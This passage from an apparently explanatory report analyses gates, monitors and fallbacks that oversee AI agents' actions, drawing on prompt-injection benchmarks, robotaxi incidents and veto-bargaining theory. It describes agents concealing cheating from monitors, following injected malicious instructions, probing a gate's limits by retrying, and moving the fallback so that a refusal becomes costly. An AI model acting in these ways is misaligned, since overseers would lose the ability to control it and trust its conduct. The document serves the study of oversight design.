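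Hu and colleagues propose a way to avoid both problems. They confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a designated set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments this could prevent even cheating that the monitors missed, though they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

Hochberg considers two other remedies. Developers can repair the flaw that rewards cheating, or they can reward an agent for honestly reporting that it can't do a task. In the example with payoffs of 0.05 and 0.35, the reward for reporting an unsolvable task would have to exceed 0.35. This reward also helps at the gate, because it gives the agent something harmless to propose when it can't complete the task within the rules.

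A company that releases whichever version of a model its gate blocks least often is also selecting for whatever passes, even if it never uses the gate's verdicts in training. Hochberg therefore recommends checking the result with a second monitor that plays no part in training or in choosing the version. Suppose both monitors catch 90% of open cheating, but the first catches 50% of concealed cheating and the second catches 80%. If the model cheats openly in 20% of its runs, each monitor flags 18% of all runs. If training halves the cheating and the rest stays open, each flags 9%. If the model cheats as often as before but now conceals it, the first flags 10% and the second flags 16%.

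## How agents respond to being refused

The formulas for retrying take the odds on each new attempt as given. After a refusal, a real agent may repeat the call, correct it, try another route or give up, so the same gate can work well with one agent and badly with another. A gate's error rates on a fixed list of proposals don't show how an agent will respond.

### Two systems that differ only after a block

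Ray proves this with two imaginary systems. Each makes two proposals, and the first is harmful with probability $q$. The checker gives every proposal the same score, so it can't tell harmful proposals from harmless ones. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is harmless in both systems. The two systems therefore behave identically without a gate, and their checkers have identical error rates. If the gate blocks the first proposal, system A stops or proposes something harmless, while system B makes a new harmful proposal with probability $r$.

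A designer who tolerates no harm at all has to block the first proposal in both systems. In A the gate can then allow the second, but in B it has to block that one too. The average number of harmless proposals blocked per run is

$$\text{A: } 1-q, \qquad \text{B: } (1-q)+(1-r).$$

If $q$ is 20% and $r$ is 50%, the result is 0.8 in A and 1.3 in B. The designer can't detect this difference by collecting more data from runs without a gate, because the two systems produce the same data in those runs.

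In a closed loop, the decision to block also depends on what is likely to come next. Ray shows that the best gate blocks a proposal when

$$\lambda p - w(1-p) \ge \Gamma,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the proposal is harmful, $\lambda$ is the weight on harm, and $w$ is the cost of blocking something harmless. $\Gamma$ is how much more the rest of the task should cost after a block than after an approval. On a fixed list of proposals $\Gamma$ is zero, and the rule reduces to an ordinary threshold.

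A second example shows why a gate should remember what it refused. Suppose 40% of first proposals look suspicious, and 80% of these are harmful. The other 60% look innocent, and 20% of these are harmful. If the gate allows the first proposal, the task ends. If it blocks the first proposal, the agent makes a second one that always looks innocent. This second proposal is harmful 60% of the time if the first looked suspicious, and 2% of the time if the first looked innocent. If the designer accepts a 5% risk of harm per task, a gate that remembers the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per task, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold.

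### The same tasks with and without a gate

Ray also measured the effect on a real agent, a small 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 949 AgentDojo runs covering banking, messaging, travel and office work, the agent could encounter malicious instructions in its tools' output. Ray repeated the runs with two gates that used different judges and thresholds.

| | No gate | Light gate | Heavy gate |
|---|---|---|---|
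| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The heavy gate prevented nearly all the attacks by blocking almost four calls in five. Much of the resulting loss in task completion was in tasks that were never at risk. In the 560 office runs, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the heavy gate cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%.

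Ray reran the 389 runs from the other three areas to compare results task by task. In 34 of them the attack succeeded only without the heavy gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with the gate. Ray takes the five as proof that a block can divert an agent into a different harmful course. That surely can happen, but some of the five may be chance, because the number of successful attacks also changed between the original runs and the reruns, from 45 to 38 without a gate and from 4 to 9 with the heavy gate. Comparing two sets of runs without any gate would show how many such reversals occur anyway. With the light gate, the attack succeeded only without the gate in 29 runs and only with it in 22, so the gate appeared to cause almost as many successful attacks as it prevented.

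A judge's score on a fixed test was also a poor guide to its value as a gate. Gemma-2-9B ranked malicious banking instructions above harmless ones 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the heavy gate's 3-billion-parameter judge. As a gate on banking runs, Gemma blocked up to 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9, and task completion dropped from 41% to 33%. The 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks to zero, but by blocking 91% of calls. The fixed test used short instructions rather than the tool calls a gate has to judge, which probably explains part of the mismatch.

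*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) found a similar gap with agents that operate a desktop computer. Its best guard judged 324 fixed actions with 79.9% accuracy. The guard then checked an agent's actions on 45 ordinary tasks, in environments where a careless shortcut could do damage, such as overwriting someone's files. The share of tasks that the agent completed unsafely fell only from 37.8% to 33.3%. The number it completed safely stayed the same, so the net effect was that two unsafe completions became unfinished tasks. Not all of the gap is due to the agent's reactions, because the guard was also much less accurate on actions from these tasks.

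### Naming the broken rule

A designer can partly influence how an agent reacts to a refusal through the message that comes with it. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared a bare refusal with an informative one. Their gate checks the tool calls of customer-service agents against rules written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Before each call, the gate takes a snapshot of the company's database and reads the record of earlier events. It allows the call only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds and no prohibition applies. If information is missing, it refuses. A proof guarantees that the running program decides exactly as the formal rules prescribe.

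One rule requires the customer to confirm the exact change before the agent makes it. If an agent tries to exchange an item without asking, it learns from a bare refusal only that the call did not run. An informative refusal also includes the rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange. In both cases the agent has to write the next call itself.

The researchers ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks, once under each condition.

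| | No gate | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran and changed something | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refusals followed by the same call, refused again | – | 30% | 22% |
| Refused actions later carried out within the rules | – | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the gate runs only what its rules allow. The 33 is a minimum because nobody could check afterwards whether customers had really agreed. Those 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs, so the gate removed a known violation from about 2% of runs. Agents completed clearly fewer tasks when the gate gave bare refusals, but when refusals included the rule and hint, the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

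The Lean rules cover only part of the companies' written policies. A language model that checked the transcripts against the full policies still found a violation in 6.5% of the runs with informative refusals, compared with 9.7% without a gate. An audit found that some of the remaining flags were errors by the checking model, and others concerned requirements that the rules leave out.

The recovery rate was only 9.1%, partly because many of the refused actions should never have gone ahead. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 rule-based refusals by what would have fixed them. In 344 cases nothing would have, because the action was forbidden outright or the agent had already done it. In 534 the agent had called the wrong tool, usually one that belonged to the customer's own device. Another 298 needed an earlier step, such as identifying the customer, 252 needed different details in the call,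 and 185 needed the customer's approval.

When an agent did recover, it usually finished the task. It solved about three-quarters of the runs with a recovered action, whichever kind of refusal it had received, but only about 35% of the runs with a refusal and no recovery. The message therefore seems to help by making recoveries more common, not by making each one more useful. (The runs without a recovery may also have been harder to begin with.)

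The hint helped some models more than others. The smallest model repeated refused calls as often with the hint as without it, and recovered five actions either way. The second smallest went from 1.9 attempts per refused action to 1.4 with the hint. The largest recovered ten actions instead of three, but completed fewer tasks, 71.2% against 75.9%. That drop looks like chance. Of the 73 tasks it solved under only one of the two conditions, 51 involved no refusal under either, so in those 51 the difference must have come from the simulated customers and the model's own randomness. The same randomness could also explain the hint's overall two-point advantage.

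Most of the lost tasks were in retail, where completion fell by about eight percentage points with either kind of refusal. One retail rule, stricter than the benchmark's own policy, let the agent modify each order only once and stopped 158 calls. An agent that has already used its one change to an order can't recover, however clear the refusal message is.

Explanations may matter more when a legitimate task contains a harmful part. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing guards on harmless tasks with a harmful instruction inserted. Even when the guards noticed the risk, fewer than 38% of the attacks failed, and the agents completed the original task in under 3% of cases. The researchers then trained a guard with three verdicts: proceed, refuse and update. An "update" stops the action and sends the agent an analysis of what is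 wrong with its plan, so it can write a new one.

For one agent, Sun and colleagues compared this guard with an existing one in the same setup, on requests that contained an inserted instruction. The attacks succeeded about equally often, at 11.6% with the new guard and 9.8% with the old, but the agent completed 60.8% of its tasks with the new guard and only 1.3% with the old. Across all the agents and both kinds of insertion, the new guard raised average task completion from 28.5% with no guard to 68.6%, because many unguarded agents had followed the inserted instruction instead of doing their task. The guard was trained on thousands of examples of this kind of problem, so the gain may be smaller on tasks that go wrong in other ways.

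### Loops and cascades

An agent that doesn't understand a refusal may get stuck. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel policy that requires the agent to check the distance before it books anything. A gate can block the booking every time, but the agent may keep trying to book and never check the distance. In the paper's experiments, agents under guards that gave no guidance often kept repeating blocked calls.

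They scored each agent by the share of tasks it completed within the rules in all five runs. On one set of 47 tasks, Google's open model Gemma 4 scored 51% with no guard. It scored 62%, 47% and 28% with three existing guards, and 72% with MENTOR, which also suggests a permitted call. Each figure has a standard error of about seven points, so among the existing guards, only the one that scored 28% differs clearly from no guard. Anand and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to the loops, but a guard that misjudges calls would also lower the score.

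A loop is the simplest kind of *refusal cascade*, in which one rejection leads to further rejections or to an abandoned task. On long tasks, even a very accurate gate gives cascades many chances to start. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so if its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a task of 200 checked actions is

$$1 - 0.996^{200} \approx 55\%.$$

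False blocks average only 0.8 per task, and an agent that finds another way each time loses little. The damage depends on how likely the next attempt is to be refused too. The table uses Claude Code's limit of three refusals in a row.

| Chance that a refusal leads to another | False blocks per task | Chance of three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (no connection) | 0.8 | 0.001% |
| 22% | 1.0 | 3.8% |
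| 30% | 1.1 | 6.9% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 18% |

The 22% and 30% are how often agents in the LeanGuard study repeated a refused call, with and without a hint respectively. They are only a rough guide here because most of those refusals were correct. After a mistaken refusal, the agent has no missing step to supply, and a hint may mislead it. The middle column shows why a cascade is easy to overlook. Going from no connection to 30% raises the average number of false blocks by about 40%, but makes a halted task thousands of times more likely.

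Correct refusals can start a cascade too. In a second experiment, Sankar and colleagues put their gate in front of agents in seven simulated workplaces and let the agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of attacks directly from the user fell from 57.9% to 5.9% of runs, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

In the medical tasks, one refusal could make later calls fail. An agent first had to register the patient, and the gate refused because registration changes a record. Later calls then failed because the patient did not exist. The gate blocked more than ten calls per harmless medical task on average, and almost none of these tasks succeeded. Of the 1,918 harmless tasks that agents completed only without the gate, 992 first went wrong at patient registration. Another 810 first went wrong at some other change that the agent had no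 permission to make. Only 103 first went wrong at a call that the gate refused because it lacked information or could not determine what the call would do.

Apart from those 103, hardly any of the losses came from a mistake by the gate. It enforced the permissions it had, but they didn't fit the work. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require a change to a record, agents completed 75% of them with or without the gate, while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The low attack rates elsewhere are weaker evidence about the gate's judgement, because an agent that isn't allowed to change anything can't make a harmful change.

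### When a stricter gate refuses less often

Gu and Zhu prove that the most permissive safe gate can cause far more refusals than a stricter one when an AI agent can propose again after being refused. Each new attempt requires another call to the model. In classical supervisory control, an event that the supervisor disables doesn't happen, so it is roughly true that the gate with the fewest restrictions also interferes least.

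Their example is a room with a forbidden action inside, and a software agent could face the same choice. Suppose it can finish a job directly or by first opening an administration console. Opening the console is harmless because the gate can refuse the one dangerous command there. The agent proposes opening the console with probability $a$ and taking the direct route otherwise. Once in the console, it proposes the dangerous command with probability $b$ and otherwise finishes the job. After a refusal, it chooses again with the same odds.

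The most permissive gate lets the agent into the console and then refuses the dangerous command as often as necessary. A stricter gate refuses to open the console at all. The expected numbers of refusals are

$$\text{most permissive: } \frac{ab}{1-b}, \qquad \text{stricter: } \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

With $a$ at 50%, they compare as follows:

| Chance of proposing the dangerous command ($b$) | Refusals, most permissive gate | Refusals, stricter gate |
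|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 67% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 1 |
| 99% | 49.5 | 1 |

As $b$ approaches 100%, the ratio grows without limit. Gu and Zhu suggest that $b$ could be this high if a malicious instruction to run the dangerous command stays in the agent's context. Capping the number of model calls limits the expense, but the task may fail as a result. With 20 calls and $b$ at 99%, the agent runs out of calls 41% of the time under the permissive gate and about once in a million runs under the stricter one.

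The general rule compares two costs. If $J$ is the lowest expected number of refusals from a given state onwards, the gate should refuse a safe action when

$$J(\text{state after the action}) > 1 + J(\text{present state}).$$

The 1 counts the refusal itself. In the example, the rule closes the console once $b$ exceeds two-thirds. The rule only removes permissions from a gate that is already safe, so a wrong estimate of the agent's habits can waste calls but can't cause harm. For the release agent with its separate publishing step, Gu and Zhu apply a version that counts all model calls, and assume that the agent asks to deploy too early only after the tests have run. The gate should then require the security scan before the tests if the probability of such a request is above 43/60, or about 72%.

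The stricter gate looks worse by the usual measures. It deliberately blocks a harmless action, so it has a higher false-block rate on any fixed list of proposals, and it isn't transparent in Ray's sense. Its advantage appears only in counts of refusals over whole tasks.

The weak point in Gu and Zhu's cost calculation is its assumption that an agent's odds stay the same after a refusal. They acknowledge that a language model may adapt, repeat itself or give up, and the LeanGuard runs include both recoveries and repeated calls. The calculation also requires the gate to keep its list of currently permitted actions secret, whereas LeanGuard's hints disclose what is missing. Even a bare refusal gives the agent some information about what the gate forbids.

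## What a veto is worth when the fallback is bad

In Gu and Zhu's calculation, every refusal has the same minor consequence, one more call to the model. In practice, the consequences depend on the fallback. Refusing a badly worded email does almost no harm, but refusing a self-driving car's proposed route can be dangerous because the car is still moving.

Designers usually choose among four fallbacks: do nothing, halt, ask a person, or hand over to a simpler system that they trust.

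### Doing nothing, halting and asking

Doing nothing is safe when the situation stays acceptable without the action. Inaction can't break a prohibition, but Ray notes that this result ignores delays and other side effects of blocking an action. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), which proposes contracts for supervising high-risk agents, mentions an agent preparing a medication order. A gate that blocks the order can't cause an overdose, but a patient who needs the drug goes without it.

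Halting is safe when the task can stop at any point without harm. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tests several gates on an agent that handles requests such as cancelling a reservation. Under the strictest gate, a change that still fails the check after two corrections doesn't go through, and the episode ends. The customer keeps the reservation and can try again. Under the next strictest gate, the last draft goes through even if it fails, so the checker can only delay a change.

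A halt is more dangerous on a road. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis suddenly stopped in Wuhan, according to the OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026). The Republic reported that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) attributes the safety stops to a suspected system failure and reports minor collisions but no injuries. Stopping may be sensible for one car that can't rely on its own systems, but much less so for a hundred at once. After a similar stoppage in San Francisco in December 2025, Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some halted robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order.

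Pulling over can be worse than stopping in place. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs a 2023 accident in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her some 20 feet. Its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, and remote staff connected only after it had started moving. The manoeuvre was meant to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman explains that this term means a stable stop, which need not have the lowest risk.

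The car chose its fallback using the same faulty picture of its surroundings that had led it to misjudge the crash. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that a single sensing failure can undermine both the decision to block an action and the fallback. In the survey's example, a robot carrying a mug is not allowed to enter a restricted area. It can put the mug down instead, but only if a suitable surface is within reach, and doing so leaves the delivery unfinished.

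Asking a person is safe when the situation can wait and somebody is free to answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day during the San Francisco power cut. The cars treat such signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. So many asked at once that requests backed up, and the delays added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and warns of the danger when robotaxis lose contact with the people who assist them.

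Such a backlog can grow quickly. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute, there is hardly any wait when 90 arrive each minute. At 120, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes six minutes to reach a person. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so they can cross dark traffic signals more decisively. *Trust Is Not a Score* recommends that designers name who is responsible for the fallback, set a deadline for an answer, and track the queue and the reviewers' workload. A deadline also requires a second fallback for when nobody answers, like the one Claude Code has for running without a user.

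### A backup that takes over in time

Control engineers have a standard design for systems in which neither doing nothing nor stopping abruptly is safe. In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system, and a simple, proven one can take over. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with list sorting. A fast but unverified program sorts the list first. A protective layer lets it rearrange the items but not change them, and a checker confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

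In a physical system, a monitor often can't tell whether a command is correct. It can still ask whether the backup could cope with what the command leads to. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe, and let $f(s,u)$ be the state that command $u$ produces from state $s$. The monitor allows $u$ only if

$$f(s,u) \in R.$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. The backup controller can only brake, reducing the speed by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. The monitor decides every half-second, and the car covers 10 metres between decisions. At 60 metres from the obstacle, the monitor can let the complex controller continue, because 50 metres will remain at the next decision. At 45 metres it must switch to the backup, even if the complex controller was about to brake.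 If it waits another half-second, the backup has only 35 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h. A gate with no backup could block the command to continue, but the car would keep moving.

Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, and the aircraft should always fly within the limits that the secondary controller can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic ground-collision avoidance system whose backup is a single predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

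The guarantee depends on three conditions that Sha says engineers must verify. Faults in the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the backup, the backup must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the designers assumed possible.

False alarms are a serious problem if the backup keeps control forever, as it does in the traditional design. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, therefore hand control back to the complex controller and retrain it while the system runs. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also lets the complex controller resume once the system is safe and stable. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) goes further by letting the complex and safe parts cooperate in perceiving the surroundings.

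The backup doesn't always need to be proven safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with checks while the system runs. In designs of this kind, the system can always return to the last plan it found to be safe. In one case study, the architecture prevents collisions among F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issue unsafe commands.

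An AI agent can use a similar arrangement when there is an older, simpler way to do the job. If a gate blocks a new version of a website, the old version can keep running. But no slow, proven program could take over writing a legal brief or diagnosing an unusual fault. For such work, the designer has to choose among the other three fallbacks.

### Take it or leave it

A gate that refuses everything breaks no prohibition but achieves nothing, an outcome that nonblocking supervision rules out. Such a gate always produces the fallback. Economists worked out in the 1970s that the fallback also determines how much an overseer can gain from refusing a single proposal.

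Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes on public budgets. An official proposes a budget, and voters can only accept it or fall back on an amount set by law. The official wants the largest budget that will pass.

The same reasoning works for any choice along a line. Suppose the overseer wants 0, the proposer wants 8, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own favourite. If a refusal leaves things at 10, the overseer will accept anything up to 10, so the proposer asks for 8 and gets it. If a refusal leaves things at 3, the overseer rejects anything above 3, so the proposer can get at most 3.

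| Result of a refusal | Outcome without a veto | Outcome with a veto | How much closer the veto brings the overseer to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| −5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If $q$ is the result of a refusal, the outcome is the smaller of 8 and $|q|$, and the veto is worth

$$\max(0,\ 8-|q|).$$

The veto guarantees the overseer an outcome no worse than the fallback, and the proposer can keep any further gain. In the third row, a refusal would leave the outcome 5 below the overseer's ideal, so the proposer can go 5 above it. The overseer is then no better off than after a refusal, while the proposer is 3 away from its favourite outcome instead of 13. In the last row, the overseer ends up 2 better off than after a refusal, but only because the proposer doesn't want to go beyond 8.

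Romer and Rosenthal's model implies that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some taxes without asking them. Suppose a typical voter wants to spend €5 million on schools and dislikes spending too much and too little equally. If a refusal means no schools, the voter will accept anything up to €10 million. If the district may spend €4 million without a vote, the voter will accept at most €6 million. Similarly, a doctor can more easily refuse a new prescription if the hospital lets an agent renew the patient's existing one without approval.

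Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer knows the voters' preferences, makes only one proposal and can't influence the fallback. The last assumption often fails for AI agents, because an agent's earlier actions help determine the fallback. An agent moving a database might shut down the old server before it asks for permission to start the new one, so that a refusal would leave the company with no database. If approved steps have moved the fallback from 3 to 10, the veto's value has fallen from 5 to zero, although the gate is unchanged. This can happen without any bad intent. To prevent it, a gate has to check before each step how much harm refusing the next one would do, much as a Simplex monitor checks that the backup can still take over safely.

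### Proposing again

The bargaining changes when the proposer can try again after a veto, particularly if the proposer doesn't know what the overseer wants. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a proposer who can make offers indefinitely.

In an example that fits their model, an agent asks for a computing budget, and a refusal leaves the budget at zero. The agent wants €100, and the overseer wants either €40 or €75, but the agent doesn't know which. An overseer who wants €40 prefers any budget up to €80 to nothing, so the agent could ask for €80 and get it in either case.

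Alternatively, the agent could ask for €100 first and come down to €80 after a refusal. But a €75 overseer who expects this will refuse €100 and wait. Economists have studied the same problem in sellers who can't convince patient buyers that the price will stay high. This suggests that a proposer is in a weaker position when it can try again.

The agent can avoid this by starting low, which Ali and colleagues call "leapfrogging". It first asks for slightly under €50. A €40 overseer accepts, because the next request will be for €100, which she likes less than €0. A €75 overseer refuses, because €100 is slightly closer to her ideal. Once she refuses, the agent knows she wants €75 and has no reason to ask for less than €100. She accepts €100 because the alternative is €0. If there is an 80% chance that the overseer wants €75, the agent can expect about €90 from leapfrogging, compared with €80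 from asking for €80. Leapfrogging is better whenever that chance is above 60%.

Ali and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the proposer can do almost as well as if it could commit to a series of offers in advance. Both sides must be patient, and the overseer's dissatisfaction must grow with the square of the outcome's distance from her ideal. The proposer's best menu, if it could offer one, must also be an unbroken range of options ending at its own favourite.

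The same game can also have an equilibrium that favours the overseer. In it, the proposer starts with high demands but compromises quickly, and the overseer gets roughly what she wants unless her wishes are extreme. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects of the other, so the theory doesn't predict whether extra rounds will help the overseer.

Many automated gates accept any proposal at least as good as the fallback, so an agent can find a gate's limit by trial and error. With a fallback of 3, the agent could propose 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and finally 3, and reach the same outcome as a proposer who knew the overseer's preferences from the start. A limit on retries makes this riskier, because the agent may run out of attempts and end up with the fallback.

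### A rule fixed in advance

An overseer can do better by committing to refuse some proposals she prefers to the fallback. In the example on the line with a fallback of −5, she could announce that she will accept only 0. The proposer would then offer 0, because that is 8 from its favourite and a refusal would leave it 13 away. With a fallback of 10, she could hold the proposer to about 6 instead of 8. With a fallback of 3, commitment wouldn't help her, because the proposer would rather be refused than offer anything closer to 0.

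Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, prove a general guarantee for such rules. An agent examines $n$ candidate solutions and proposes one. The overseer sees only that proposal, and accepts it if its value to her is at least $\theta$, a threshold she has announced in advance. With a suitable threshold, she can expect at least half of what she would get by examining all $n$ herself and taking the best, however far the agent's interests differ from hers.

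The threshold is the *median* value of the best candidate, meaning that the best of the $n$ is equally likely to be above or below it. (If exact ties are possible, she may have to exclude proposals worth exactly $\theta$.) Let $x_i$ be the value of candidate $i$ to the overseer, and $x_*$ the value of the best one. The best can't exceed the threshold by more than all the candidates' excesses over it added together, so

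$$E[x_*] \le \theta + \sum_i E[\max(x_i-\theta,\,0)].$$

Half the time at least one candidate passes, which contributes at least $\theta/2$ to the overseer's average. For any given candidate, there is at least an even chance that none of the others passes, in which case the agent has to propose that candidate if it passes. The overseer therefore also receives at least half of each candidate's expected excess, so her total is at least half of the right-hand side.

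Suppose there are ten candidates, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the overseer. If she did the search herself, she would get 90.9 on average.

| Overseer's rule | Chance that a candidate passes | Average value if the agent prefers what she likes least | Average value if the agent's preferences are unrelated to hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 9 | 50 |
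| Accept 80 or more | 89% | 78 | 80 |
| Accept 93.3 or more | 50% | 48 | 48 |

The last row uses the median threshold from the proof. With it, the overseer gets just over half of 90.9, but a lower threshold does much better here. The proof's threshold has to work for every distribution of values. For example, suppose nearly every candidate is worth 1 to the overseer, but one search in a hundred also turns up a candidate worth 100, which the agent likes less. If she accepts both kinds, the agent proposes one worth 1, and if she accepts only the rare kind, she gets 100 one time in a hundred, which also averages 1. If she searched herself, she would average almost 2, so no rule can guarantee more than half in general.

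If the agent's preferences are unrelated to the overseer's, the overseer can secure about 63% by setting a threshold. When there are many candidates, she can secure close to 74.5% if she also knows how much each proposal benefits the agent and demands more from those that benefit it most.

Similar guarantees hold when the options are known in advance and the agent must investigate them, at a cost, to find out which work. The overseer scores each option by dividing the cost of investigating it by its chance of working, then subtracting the result from its value. An option worth 100 that costs 10 to investigate and works half the time scores 80. If she accepts only working options above a suitable score, she again secures at least half of what she could get by searching herself, after costs. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) extends such guarantees to a large class of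 search problems, though the guaranteed share varies.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg also prove that an overseer who can adopt only solutions the agent has found loses nothing by hearing a single proposal and accepting or rejecting it. For any more elaborate exchange of messages, there is an accept-or-reject rule that leads to the same result.

### When the overseer can't tell what a proposal is worth

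In some ways, these results fit AI systems better than the officials and companies the models describe. Software can keep to a threshold, whereas a person facing a deadline may accept a poor proposal because the alternative is nothing. A developer can also have a model generate exactly ten answers, so the number of candidates is known. If an agent does its own searching, the overseer usually has to guess that number. With a threshold of 80, an agent that examines two candidates instead of ten has nothing acceptable to propose 64% of the time.

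The guarantee also requires the agent to prefer an accepted proposal to a refusal. An agent trained to finish tasks probably does, but a language model may not necessarily pursue a stable interest the way the agents in these formal models do.

Even half the value of the agent's best candidate may be more than the overseer could achieve alone, because the agent may have candidates she could not find without it. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that delegating a particular kind of decision to a misaligned AI can be worthwhile if the AI is more accurate or has more options, but that trusting it with every decision would require near-perfect alignment. They also note that an AI's extra options can change which problems arise, and may include sophisticated ways of manipulating people.

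The hardest condition to meet is that the overseer must know what a proposal is worth to her. Suppose one candidate in twenty appears to be worth 100 but is actually worth −100, and the agent prefers such candidates. The others are as before, and the overseer accepts anything that appears to be worth at least 80. With ten candidates, there is a 40% chance that at least one is of this harmful kind, and the overseer's average falls from 78 to about 6. With twenty, the chance rises to 64% and the average falls to about −34. She would then do better to refuse everything, provided that the fallback really is worth zero, although the extra searching would have helped an overseer who could recognise the harm.

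## What the power to rewrite or replace adds

A veto-only overseer who refuses a proposal must accept the fallback, while one who can also replace the proposal can choose a different action. How much this helps depends mainly on whether doing nothing is safe. If things get worse by themselves, as they do in a moving car, an overseer who can replace proposals may be able to enforce rules that a veto-only overseer cannot. If refusing is already safe, the added power doesn't let the overseer enforce any new rules, but it can preserve useful work that a refusal would discard.

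### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed overseers called *shields* for agents that learn by trial and error. A shield is a program that keeps such an agent from breaking a safety rule, even while the agent is still learning.

One example in the paper is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. After opening or closing the valve, the agent must leave it that way for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres, 6 more could arrive before the agent could close it again, so the shield forbids opening above 93. For the same reason, it forbids closing below 4.

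A veto could enforce both of those limits. But suppose the valve is closed, the tank is almost empty, and the agent chooses to leave it closed. Overriding that choice requires opening the valve, which a veto-only overseer can't do.

The designer finds the safe actions by treating the environment as an opponent in a game and removing every state from which the opponent could force a violation, much as in the cat-and-mouse maze. An action is safe if it leads to a remaining state whatever the environment does next. The tank's game has 602 states.

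A shield can use this result in two ways. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each step, and the agent picks one. This is close to a veto in advance, except that the shield also guarantees that the list is never empty. A *post-posed* shield waits for the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The replacement can be any safe action, so it may be useless for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield runs the first safe action on the list, and chooses one of its own only if every ranked action is unsafe.

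Both forms interfere as little as possible. The shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the designer's model could then bring about a violation. The guarantee holds only if that model, which may be coarse, covers everything the real environment can do. If water can enter the tank at 3 litres a second, the limit of 93 is too high.

For small grid-world games, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model automatically and computes the shield once, before training begins.

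### A person as the shield

Where nobody has a model of the environment, a person can watch the agent instead. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. For 4.5 hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent was about to cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, such as moving its paddle to the bottom of the screen in Pong, the researcher sent the game a safe move instead and the agent received a penalty. A classifier trained on these decisions then took over blocking and replacing moves.

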